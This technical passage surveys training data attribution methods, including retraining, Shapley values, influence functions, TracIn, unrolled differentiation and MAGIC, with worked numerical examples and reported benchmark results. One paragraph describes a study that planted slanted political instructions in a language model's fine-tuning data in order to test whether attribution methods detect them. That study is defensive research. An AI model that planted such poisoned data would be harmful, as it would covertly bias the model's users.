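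Fixing seeds can also reduce the number of models needed to estimate an average effect. A researcher can train models in pairs that share a seed, leaving the example out of one model in each pair. If the outputs within pairs have a correlation of r, the 800 pairs in the earlier calculation fall to 800 × (1 − r), or 80 pairs when r is 0.9. The reduction is smaller if removing the example makes the paired runs diverge.

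Even the same seed does not guarantee the same model, because computers round the results of arithmetic. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when it adds from left to right and rounds each time, but 1,010 when it adds the fours first. Graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in training, split long sums among many units that may finish in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but later training steps can enlarge them.

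Developers can often make the computer add numbers in a fixed order, though this usually slows training. That order is harder to reproduce on different hardware, with a different number of processors or after a software update, so an old run may be impossible to repeat exactly even with its seed. Retraining on the unchanged data first is a useful check, because if two supposedly identical runs differ by 0.02, a difference of 0.02 after a deletion is not evidence that the deletion had an effect.

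### Effects beyond the average

Deleting either of two training examples can have the same average effect but change individual training runs differently. Panda and colleagues imagine that deleting one example raises accuracy by 0.1% every time, while deleting another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. Both average gains are 0.1%. A developer who plans to retrain once will probably gain more from deleting the first example, but one who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from deleting the second.

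Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the full range of outcomes across training runs with and without an example, an approach they call distributional training data attribution. They measure changes in the average and the variance, as well as the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of outcomes would have to move to match the other. In a toy problem of fitting a curve to points, removing one point moved the average prediction most, while removing another barely moved the average but made the predictions vary much more between random seeds.

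They also measured how often these approaches disagree. For two small networks, they made 20 versions of the training data, each missing a random tenth of the examples, and trained 50 models on each version. The overlap between the two versions that changed the average most and the two that changed the variance most was 8% for one network and 11% for the other, close to the 10% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since a variance estimated from 50 runs is typically off by about 20%. The rankings by average and by Wasserstein distance overlapped more, by 47% and 54%.

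Panda and colleagues measure an example's influence with a statistical test, by how reliably someone could tell from the result of a training run whether the training data included it. That person could report a removal that didn't happen or miss one that did, and reducing one error generally increases the other. Panda and colleagues argue that because training consists of many small steps, this trade-off approaches that of telling apart two bell curves of equal width whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The single number μ can therefore measure the influence.

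In the earlier calculation, a shift of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives μ = 0.1. The best possible guess from one trained model about whether the example was included would then be right about 52% of the time. But two curves of equal width cannot represent an example that changes only the variance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified examples whose removal mainly changed the variance, and a single number may not capture their effect.

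Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with the example and hundreds without, so Panda and colleagues designed f-INE to estimate it from one run. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, after adding instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden or abortion to the fine-tuning data. Across three random seeds, f-INE's scores varied 64% less, relative to their size, than LESS's scores. LESS is an existing method that averages the similarity between gradients. In the Biden test, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS.

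Greater stability is useful, but the experiment used only three seeds, and a stable score can still be wrong. f-INE found the planted instructions better than LESS did, but the experiment didn't test whether each instruction's score matched its actual effect. That would have required retraining many times without that instruction.

### The cost of retraining

If one training run takes a minute, which is quick even for a small image classifier, measuring the leave-one-out effect of each of 50,000 images takes 50,000 runs, or about 35 days on one machine. With 800 runs per image, it takes about 76 years. Vary and colleagues note that the computation needed for retraining limits even tests based on groups to small models. Few developers could afford to repeat the pretraining of a large language model once for this purpose, let alone hundreds of times.

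Shapley values cost far more. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) puts the exact calculation at around 2ⁿ evaluations for n examples, which is already about 10¹⁵ for 50. Researchers sample random orders instead. To get one example's value to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of orders they need is

r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where r is the width of the range in which the example's contributions fall. With a range of 1, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 18,400 orders, usually with two training runs for each. A margin of 0.01 is also too coarse for most single examples in a large dataset.

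Researchers can reduce the amount of retraining by using each run to study many examples. If they train 1,600 models, each on a random half of the data, every example is present in about 800 models and absent from about 800. Comparing these two groups gives an estimate of the example's effect, and the same 1,600 models can be used for every example in the dataset. The estimates are noisier than in the earlier calculation because the rest of the data also changes from model to model.

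But this design measures an example's effect in random halves of the data, which can differ a lot from its effect in the full dataset. If two examples are identical, each makes a difference only when the other is missing, which happens half the time, so each gets a value of one half instead of 0. With three copies, the other two are both missing a quarter of the time, so each gets one quarter. This measure is called the Banzhaf value, and it is an alternative to the Shapley value. Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values need not add up to the whole. Panda and colleagues report that Wang and Jia recommended the Banzhaf value because its rankings are the least affected by the randomness of training.

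Retraining requires far fewer models when the effect is large. If removing a suspect group shifts the average output by 0.5 instead of 0.05, the same two-standard-error calculation requires 8 models with the group and 8 without it. This makes retraining practical for checking a strong suspicion about a particular group of data, at least when the developer can run the full training or the fine-tuning stage 16 times. Using it to search for suspects among millions of examples would take a very large amount of compute.

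## Estimating an example's influence from the finished model

An influence function uses the finished model's gradients and the curvature of its training loss to estimate a training example's effect without retraining. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to study how single observations affect a fitted model. Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), and many later methods build on their formula.

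### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

average loss + ε × (loss on z)

At the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss was zero. The extra term adds a pull of ε × g, where g is the gradient of the loss on z, and the weights have to move until the gradient of the average loss cancels that pull. How far they move depends on the Hessian, H, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. If the weights move by Δ, the gradient of the average loss changes by about HΔ, so at the new minimum

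HΔ + εg = 0, and therefore Δ = −εH⁻¹g

Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The weights then move by about H⁻¹g/n. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test case, g_test, gives the effect on that loss:

change in test loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g

A positive result means that the test loss would rise without z, so z was helpful. Koh and Liang's score has the opposite sign because they defined it as the effect of adding weight to z. In papers that follow their definition, a positive score means that z was harmful, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

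The gradient g measures how strongly a training step on z would still change the weights at the end of training. If the model fits an example perfectly, this gradient is zero and so is the estimated influence. The two identical examples in the previous section, which the model fitted exactly, would also both score zero. Examples that the model fits badly get larger influence estimates, and Koh and Liang note that outliers can dominate.

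The inverse Hessian accounts for how much moving the weights would increase the loss on the other examples. Suppose a model has two weights, and the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. Example P has the gradient (2, 0), example Q has (0, 1), and the test case has (1, 1). Ignoring the factor 1/n, multiplying the gradients directly gives P a score of 2 and Q a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature first changes the scores to 0.2 for P and 1 for Q. P has the larger gradient, but moving the first weight would greatly increase the loss on other examples, so removing Q affects the test case more.

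Koh and Liang showed the same thing with a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the calculation, every training image of a 7 seemed to help with a test image of a 7, and every 1 seemed to do harm. When they included it, many of the harmful images were 7s. The classifier processed these 7s so differently from the test image that training on them made it less likely to label the test image a 7.

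### An example with three numbers

The mean of a list of numbers is about the smallest model one can train. It has one weight, θ, and training finds the θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)² over the numbers x. For 1, 2 and 6, that θ is their mean, 3.

At θ = 3, the gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so H is 1. The formula predicts that removing 6 will change the estimate by −3/3 = −1, from 3 to 2. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

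The prediction is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the loss for all three numbers. Removing 6 also removes a third of that curvature, so the remaining numbers put up less resistance. For any list, the exact change is (mean − x)/(n − 1), while the formula gives (mean − x)/n. The difference shrinks quickly as the list grows:

| Numbers in the list (mean 3) | Actual change when a 6 is removed | Predicted change |
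|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 30 | −0.1034 | −0.1 |
| 300 | −0.01003 | −0.01 |

The exact formula for linear regression given earlier corrects for this by subtracting the example's own contribution from the denominator. Without that correction, the formula gives 0.16 instead of 0.2 for the effect of example A under least squares.

The estimate can be very accurate when the dataset is large and the model is simple. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the results of retraining for the 500 images with the largest predicted influence on a test image.

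### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, that training has reached the minimum, and that removing the example is a small change. Deep networks can violate all of these assumptions.

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point that training reaches from any start. The loss of a deep network has many low points, so retraining without an example may lead to a different one. The formula describes only the region around the weights from the original run.

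A deep network's Hessian can also have zero or negative curvature in some directions. The Hessian has no inverse if the curvature is zero in any direction, and if the curvature is negative, the loss curves downwards and the calculation no longer describes a minimum. In the earlier w² model with the targets 3 and 0, the curvature is 3w² − 1.5, which is negative when w is between −0.71 and 0.71. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that cannot have negative curvature for the usual losses. They then add a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

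The choice of damping can change the ranking. With a damping of 10, P's score becomes 2/(10 + 10) = 0.1 and Q's becomes 1/(1 + 10) ≈ 0.09, so P ranks first again. Strong damping makes the damped curvatures nearly equal, so the ranking approaches the one the gradients alone would give.

Developers often stop training before reaching the minimum, for lack of time or to prevent overfitting, and this can make the influence formula inaccurate. In the w² model, w was 1.0272 after one step on A and one on B, and A's true leave-one-out effect on the output was 0.245. At that weight, the formula gives 1.23, about five times the true effect, because it estimates A's effect on a model trained to its minimum and this model took only two steps.

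Removing one example from billions is a small change, but removing all the documents from one website may not be. The formula then extrapolates a straight line over a longer distance, so the curvature it leaves out causes a larger error.

### Early comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang also tested a small convolutional image classifier, with encouraging results. They retrained it by continuing from the finished weights, which made the new weights more likely to stay near the old ones.

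Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this success would extend to other networks. They first used measurements of iris flowers to train networks so small that they could calculate the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it sharply.

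These figures come from only the test case with the highest loss and the most influential sixth of the training examples. Basu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the estimates varied considerably between test cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even the effects they measured by retraining were noisy.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

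- The warm-start gap arises because the formula describes a model that continues from its finished weights, while true retraining starts again.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the effect of penalising movement away from the finished weights.
- The non-convergence gap arises because further training would have changed an unfinished model anyway, even with all of its data.
- Linearisation error comes from treating a curved response as a straight line.
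- Solver error comes from calculating the inverse Hessian only approximately.

In tests on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues therefore argued that influence functions accurately estimate something different from what people usually want to know. They called it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the weights near the finished ones that would fit the chosen example less well while changing the model's outputs on the training data as little as possible.

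To check this, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, from the training data of five image classifiers. The table gives the rank correlation they reported between the influence estimates and each kind of measured effect on the test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
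| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates were useless for predicting the result of retraining from scratch, but most of them predicted the PBRF well. Bae and colleagues point out that someone looking for mislabelled examples does not need the exact result of retraining, and the PBRF may serve them just as well. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how a model came to behave as it does, because it describes a small adjustment to the finished model, not the many thousands of steps of the original training.

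Basu and colleagues blamed depth and width for making the estimates worse. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth, and in their tests wider networks had a smaller linearisation error.

Later work suggests that the estimates may be more accurate than early comparisons with retraining implied. Those comparisons used one new run for each removed example, so the noise between runs that Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured may have hidden much of the agreement. The early results show that one estimate and one retraining run can easily disagree, but not that influence functions fail to predict average effects.

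### Scaling to language models

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with 124 million weights, such as the smallest GPT-2, it would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang used a standard method to avoid storing it. A computer can multiply the Hessian by any one vector with about as much computation as a gradient takes, and it can approximate H⁻¹g_test by repeating such multiplications. It does this once per test case, then multiplies the result by the gradient of each training example. But according to Zhu and Cangelosi, the approximation often takes thousands of repetitions, which is a lot of computation for a large model.

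An alternative is to approximate the Hessian one layer at a time. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, each entry of the gradient is one input times one output gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with one of the layer's outputs. A method called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) therefore approximates the layer's block of the Hessian using two much smaller matrices, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the output gradients vary together. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block has 256 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 32 million in total.

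This saving depends on ignoring interactions between layers and treating each layer's inputs as unrelated to its output gradients. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which corrects some of the error.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to estimate influence in language models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential passages for smaller models often shared words with the model's answer, while those for larger models were more often related in theme and sometimes written in another language. Estimated influence fell almost to zero when a training passage gave the key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt and answer. The researchers checked their approximation against the PBRF on smaller models, so these findings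 are about estimated influence rather than what retraining would have done.

Random projection saves computation by multiplying each gradient by a fixed table of random numbers, which can reduce a billion entries to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. With 4,096 entries, the typical error in a dot product is about 1/64 of the product of the two gradients' lengths. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) used this in *TRAK*, which combines projected gradients from a handful of trained models. They reported that it matched methods that need thousands of models.

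In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) searched 160 billion tokens of pretraining text for passages that influenced a model with 8 billion weights. The passages found by their gradient-based method, TrackStar, influenced the model's answers more than those found by earlier methods. Yet BM25, a decades-old search method that matches words, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. A gradient-based method may therefore not rank a passage highly even if it contains the answer.

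These calculations still require a lot of computation. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ran a projected version of EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights, using four graphics processors. The software scored 5.6 training passages of 512 tokens per second. At that rate, scoring a trillion tokens would take about 11 years on the same machine, although developers could divide the work among many machines.

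Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy on three language models. They trained each model for 16 further steps on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, then repeated this training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time and keeping everything else fixed. They compared the estimated effects with the actual changes in loss on 64 other passages. The average rank correlations were:

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
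|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| EK-FAC with projection | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

These correlations are still modest, but they are much higher than the near-zero ones of 2022, partly because fixing the random choices removed the noise between runs. If both sets of effects follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a rank correlation of 0.40 means the method orders about 64% of pairs of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to about 74%.

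The estimates were less accurate for the two larger models, but the three models differ in more than size, so size may not be the reason. The experiment covered only a brief period of further training, and nobody has made this comparison for the full pretraining of a large model. Methods that use records from the training run as well as the finished model did better on GPT-2, with correlations of up to 0.85.

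### The linear datamodeling score

Removing passages one at a time is one way to test an attribution method. Many researchers prefer the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. This score is the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data, often half the data each.

The predictions come from the scores that the method gives to every training example for one particular output. Adding up the scores of the examples in a subset S gives the prediction for the model trained on S:

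prediction for S = sum of the scores of all examples in S

A linear datamodeling score of 1 means the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than chance. Researchers usually average the score over many outputs.

For example, the influence formula gives the numbers 1, 2 and 6 scores of −2/3, −1/3 and 1 for their effect on the mean.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Actual mean |
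|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.33 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.67 | 4 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the linear datamodeling score is a perfect 1, even though the formula's estimate of the effect of removing each number was a third too low. So a high score is evidence that a method ranks subsets well, but not that its predicted effects are the right size. A developer who wants to know whether deleting some data will reduce an error by 1% or by 10% needs to check the size of the predicted effects separately.

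The prediction also assumes that effects add up. If either of two identical documents is enough to teach a fact, no pair of scores can correctly predict the results for subsets with neither, one and both. Because the subsets leave out much of the data, the evaluation mostly tests predictions about large changes, so a method could do well on it and still be unreliable about the effect of removing one document from the full dataset.

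### When methods name different examples

Attribution methods for language models often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 of them on 35 fine-tuned models, made by training seven base models on five datasets. The methods fall into four families according to the information they use: gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity measured by a separate text-embedding model, and shared words.

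For each model, every method scored 1,000 training documents. Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. The pattern was similar across base models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one of them.

Even closely related methods could rank examples differently. Schoenegger and Roth describe the rank correlation between plain gradient methods and an influence function with an approximate Hessian as negligible, though these methods agreed more than methods from different families did. That influence function used a simpler approximation than EK-FAC, so the result may not apply to EK-FAC.

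Agreement was higher on a narrower task, in which Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Within a family of methods, the predictions were generally right more than 75% of the time. Between families, accuracy exceeded 65% only for word-matching and embedding methods. On general instruction data, accuracy fell to 56% even for two of the gradient-based methods.

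The researchers found some of the reasons by reading the top-ranked documents. Word matching often picked documents with the same prompt template as the test case. Gradient and embedding methods tended to pick documents with a similar structure or type of answer, even on unrelated topics. Some lists mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff.

Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the top-ranked documents, so their study cannot show which method was right, and more than one may have been. P and Q swapped ranks depending on whether the calculation included the Hessian, though neither version had an arithmetic error. A word-matching method finds text that resembles the output, while an influence function estimates how sensitive the finished model is to each example. Li and colleagues found that even exact effects can give different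 rankings, depending on whether examples are removed or given extra weight.

Agreement between methods does not prove that a result is correct. Two gradient-based methods start from the same gradients and may share the same errors, so their agreement on a document is weaker confirmation than it seems. Also, if a method scores ten million documents with a lot of random error, the ten highest scores will tend to belong to documents whose influence it has overestimated.

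Disagreement between methods about individual documents may matter less if the documents they rank highest come from the same source. Grouping each method's top results by source before comparing them would show whether the methods agree on the sources.

A developer can settle some disagreements between methods by removing the examples each one ranks as most influential and retraining the model. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues did this in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), using a small model trained on books from Project Gutenberg. For each of four methods, they removed the top 20, 50 and 100 passages, retrained the model each time, and measured how much the loss rose on text that the original model had generated. Removing the passages ranked highest by their own method, DABGO, raised the loss most. DABGO briefly trains the finished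 model towards and away from the generated text, then finds the training passages whose loss changes most.

The experiment covered only four generated texts, and its version of TrackStar lacked part of the usual Hessian correction, so the results are weak evidence about which method is best in general. In a quicker test, Berdoz and colleagues trained the model for one more step on each method's top passage and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. On a model trained on Wikipedia, the average change was 159% for BM25, 134% for DABGO and 4% for TrackStar. On the Gutenberg model, a text-embedding method came first and BM25 third. This test measures how a passage affects the finished model, which may differ from its effect during the original training.

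When a model is too large to retrain, a high score can justify only a suspicion that a document influenced the output. Anyone who presents such a score as evidence should therefore say which methods they tried. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

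## Following influence through successive rounds of training

Influence functions use only the finished model, so they don't account for the order of the training steps. Other methods follow the training run and calculate how each later step altered the small change that one example made to the weights. These methods can be very accurate over a short stretch of training, but their errors tend to build up over a long one.

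### Adding up an example's own steps

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced the simplest of these methods, TracIn. Each training step on an example z slightly changes the loss on a test case. TracIn estimates that change from two gradients and adds up the estimates:

TracIn score of z = sum, over the steps that used z, of learning rate × (gradient of the loss on z · gradient of the loss on the test case)

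The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. If it is positive, the step on z lowered the loss on the test case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this calculation needs no inverse Hessian.

The same idea works for an output. In the earlier model with the output w², example A raised w from 1 to 1.2, and example B then lowered it to 1.0272. At w = 1 the output rises by 2 for each unit of w, so A's TracIn score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. At w = 1.2 the rate is 2.4, so B's score is −0.1728 × 2.4 = −0.41. These scores are close to the actual changes in the output, a rise of 0.44 and then a fall of 0.385. But A's leave-one-out effect is only 0.245. A also made B's step larger by raising w, and TracIn doesn't count that effect.

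The difference is clearer for the two identical examples that raised w from 0 to 1. The first made the whole change and the second made none, so TracIn scores them 1 and 0, although each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. These scores are useful for finding which example changed w in this run. They would mislead a developer who planned to delete the first example, because the second would then raise w to 1 instead.

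Calculating gradients at every step takes too much computation, so researchers use a few saved checkpoints. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, this version gives identical examples the same score, which brings it closer to the average over random orders. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers often use only the last checkpoint. The score then leaves out the training history, and outliers can dominate it, as they can with influence functions.

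### Carrying a change through later steps

Unrolled differentiation includes the effect that TracIn leaves out. If the weight is slightly different before a training step, the gradient at that step is different too. For a model with one weight,

change after the step ≈ (1 − learning rate × curvature) × change before the step

The curvature is the second derivative of the loss on that step's batch. At w = 1.2, the curvature of B's loss is 4.32, so B's step multiplies an earlier change by 1 − 0.1 × 4.32 = 0.568. This shrinks A's change from 0.2 to 0.1136. The output's slope at the final weight is 2.054, so A's estimated effect on the output is 0.1136 × 2.054 = 0.233. The true effect is slightly larger because the formula uses a straight line to approximate a curved response.

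| Estimate of the effect on the output | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the example | 0.245 | −0.385 |
| Unrolled differentiation | 0.233 | −0.355 |
| TracIn | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| Influence function | 1.23 | −0.67 |

With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix called the Hessian, H. Each later step multiplies the change by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. A change made 1,000 steps before the end of training is multiplied this way 1,000 times. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that this approach does not require training to reach a minimum, which is why it does much better than the influence function in the table.

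Unrolling also gives the right answer for the two identical examples. The learning rate was 0.5 and the curvature was 2, so the second step multiplies the first example's change by 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

### MAGIC

Tracking each training example's effect forward through training separately would take far too much computation. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method for tracing one particular model's behaviour to its training data, avoids this by working backwards from the output.

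In the two-step example, MAGIC would start with 2.054, the rate at which the output responds to the final weight. Multiplying this by B's change of −0.1728 gives B's effect, −0.355. Multiplying 2.054 by 0.568 gives 1.167, the rate at which the output responds to the weight before B's step. Multiplying that by A's change of 0.2 gives A's effect, 0.233. In a real run, one backward pass of this kind scores every training example, but only for one output.

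The backward pass needs the weights from every training step, in reverse order. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to systems that learn by imitation, describes the obvious solution of saving a copy after each step. MAGIC instead uses a procedure called REPLAY, which saves a small number of checkpoints and repeats parts of the training to recover the weights between them. The number of checkpoints grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

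Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining with everything else fixed, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Google's open language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions and answers, MAGIC scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which a high datamodeling score alone does not guarantee. Its accuracy fell as the removed share rose towards 20%, because a straight-line estimate becomes less accurate as the training data differs more from the original.

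To get these results, the developer has to fix the seed and every other random choice, and be able to replay the run. Training also has to be smooth, which many standard procedures are not, and finding a smooth version can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary steps before the attributed part of the run were enough to make that part smooth. However, MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those earlier steps.

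Each output requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Tracing a hundred outputs would therefore take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs. For the image classifier, one backward pass took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The Gemma-2B experiment covered only fine-tuning, so its score of 0.97 is not evidence about tracing an answer to the pretraining data.

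### MAGIC over a full training run

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to language models with 86 million and 152 million weights, trained from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was arithmetic in four formats, such as worked examples and computer code. The arithmetic problems required multiplying and then adding. The test was 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in the training data.

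The calculation failed over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps. The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% growth per step multiplies it by more than 10⁵² over the whole run, and the 32-bit numbers common in this kind of computing cannot exceed about 3 × 10³⁸. For 44.7% of the training passages, the result was not a finite number.

When the researchers capped the growing quantity, every influence score was finite, but the scores predicted the results of retraining little better than chance. The linear datamodeling scores were 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. Both figures are imprecise because each is based on only 12 retrained models, but they are far below the scores for short stretches of training. Over four separate 100-step stretches in the larger model, the median scores were all at least 0.86, and three were at least 0.99. A single-checkpoint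 version of TracIn scored close to zero on the same retrained models.

In the smaller model, extending a stretch to 400 steps lowered the score to −0.08. The batch size also changed, so the length may not be the only reason.

MAGIC calculates an exact derivative, which describes the effect of an extremely small change. If changes grow by 0.45% per step, they become about 8,000 times larger over 2,000 steps. An initial shift in the weights of one part in 10,000 would then grow to about 80% according to the derivative, and the model's behaviour is unlikely to be linear over so large a shift. A correct derivative can therefore fail to predict the effect of removing a passage from the training data.

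The scores for individual passages also applied to only one run. With another seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of the same passages were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). Patterns for whole formats were more stable. Passages of worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5%, by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6.

The researchers measured the overall benefit of each format by removing one format at a time and continuing training. The larger model solved none of the 200 problems without worked examples, but solved 148 when they instead removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples used the same layout as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn the layout. A developer could act on this result without knowing which individual passage mattered.

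### Sources of error

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines why methods that follow the training run make mistakes. The researchers removed an example from a single training step, continued the run and compared the actual effects with the methods' estimates. This is a narrower test than removing an example from the whole run, which may use it several times.

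One large source of error was that the formulas did not match the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Most formulas assume that each change is the learning rate times the gradient. But developers train almost all current language models with AdamW, which sets the size of each step using running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares. Leaving out one example changes these averages, and through them many later steps.

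Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW. The table gives the rank correlations between estimated and actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tested for three of their four models.

| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
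| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but two of the three correlations were still low at the highest learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of each step as linear, while rounding and other hardware effects contributed little. The error from the linear approximation grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. Near the end of training, the formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested on the digit classifiers.

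Lowering the learning rate would make attribution more accurate, but it would also change the model that training produces, and developers choose the rate mainly to make the model good. The rate also can't be changed for a run that has already finished. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the size of the error for each example without retraining. On the digit classifiers, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. An investigator could use these estimates to discard the least reliable scores.

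MAGIC differentiates through the optimiser the developer used, so it avoids the mismatch. It still fails over a full run, which suggests that correcting the formula is not enough when training is long.

### Reducing the computation

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) presents a method called SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. If a segment has 1,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.001 and a curvature of 2, SOURCE can replace the 1,000 multiplications by 0.998 with one multiplication by 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.135. It needs a few checkpoints instead of the weights from every step, and it can handle several training stages, but it misses changes within a segment. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues did not have enough compute to run SOURCE, so their experiment does not show whether it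 would have done better than MAGIC over the full run.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes that MAGIC needs to trace many outputs. One pass can start from a weighted sum of outputs, such as twice the first plus three times the second, and return the same weighted sum of their scores. The paper's methods choose these sums carefully and estimate each output's separate scores from the results.

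A separate pass for each of 500 test images gave an average datamodeling score of 0.91 when the researchers removed 1% of the training data. The best of the new methods scored 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100. On a small language model, the corresponding scores were 0.995, 0.39 and 0.55, and that experiment covered only fine-tuning from a fixed pretrained checkpoint. So far, the new methods lose more than half of the accuracy when they use a tenth of the computation.

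Another approach, from *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025), does most of the calculation before anyone asks about a particular output. It briefly trains two copies of the finished model, one with a chosen example counted slightly more and the other with it counted slightly less, and stores the resulting changes to the weights. To estimate the example's effect on any later output, it runs the model with each change and compares the results.

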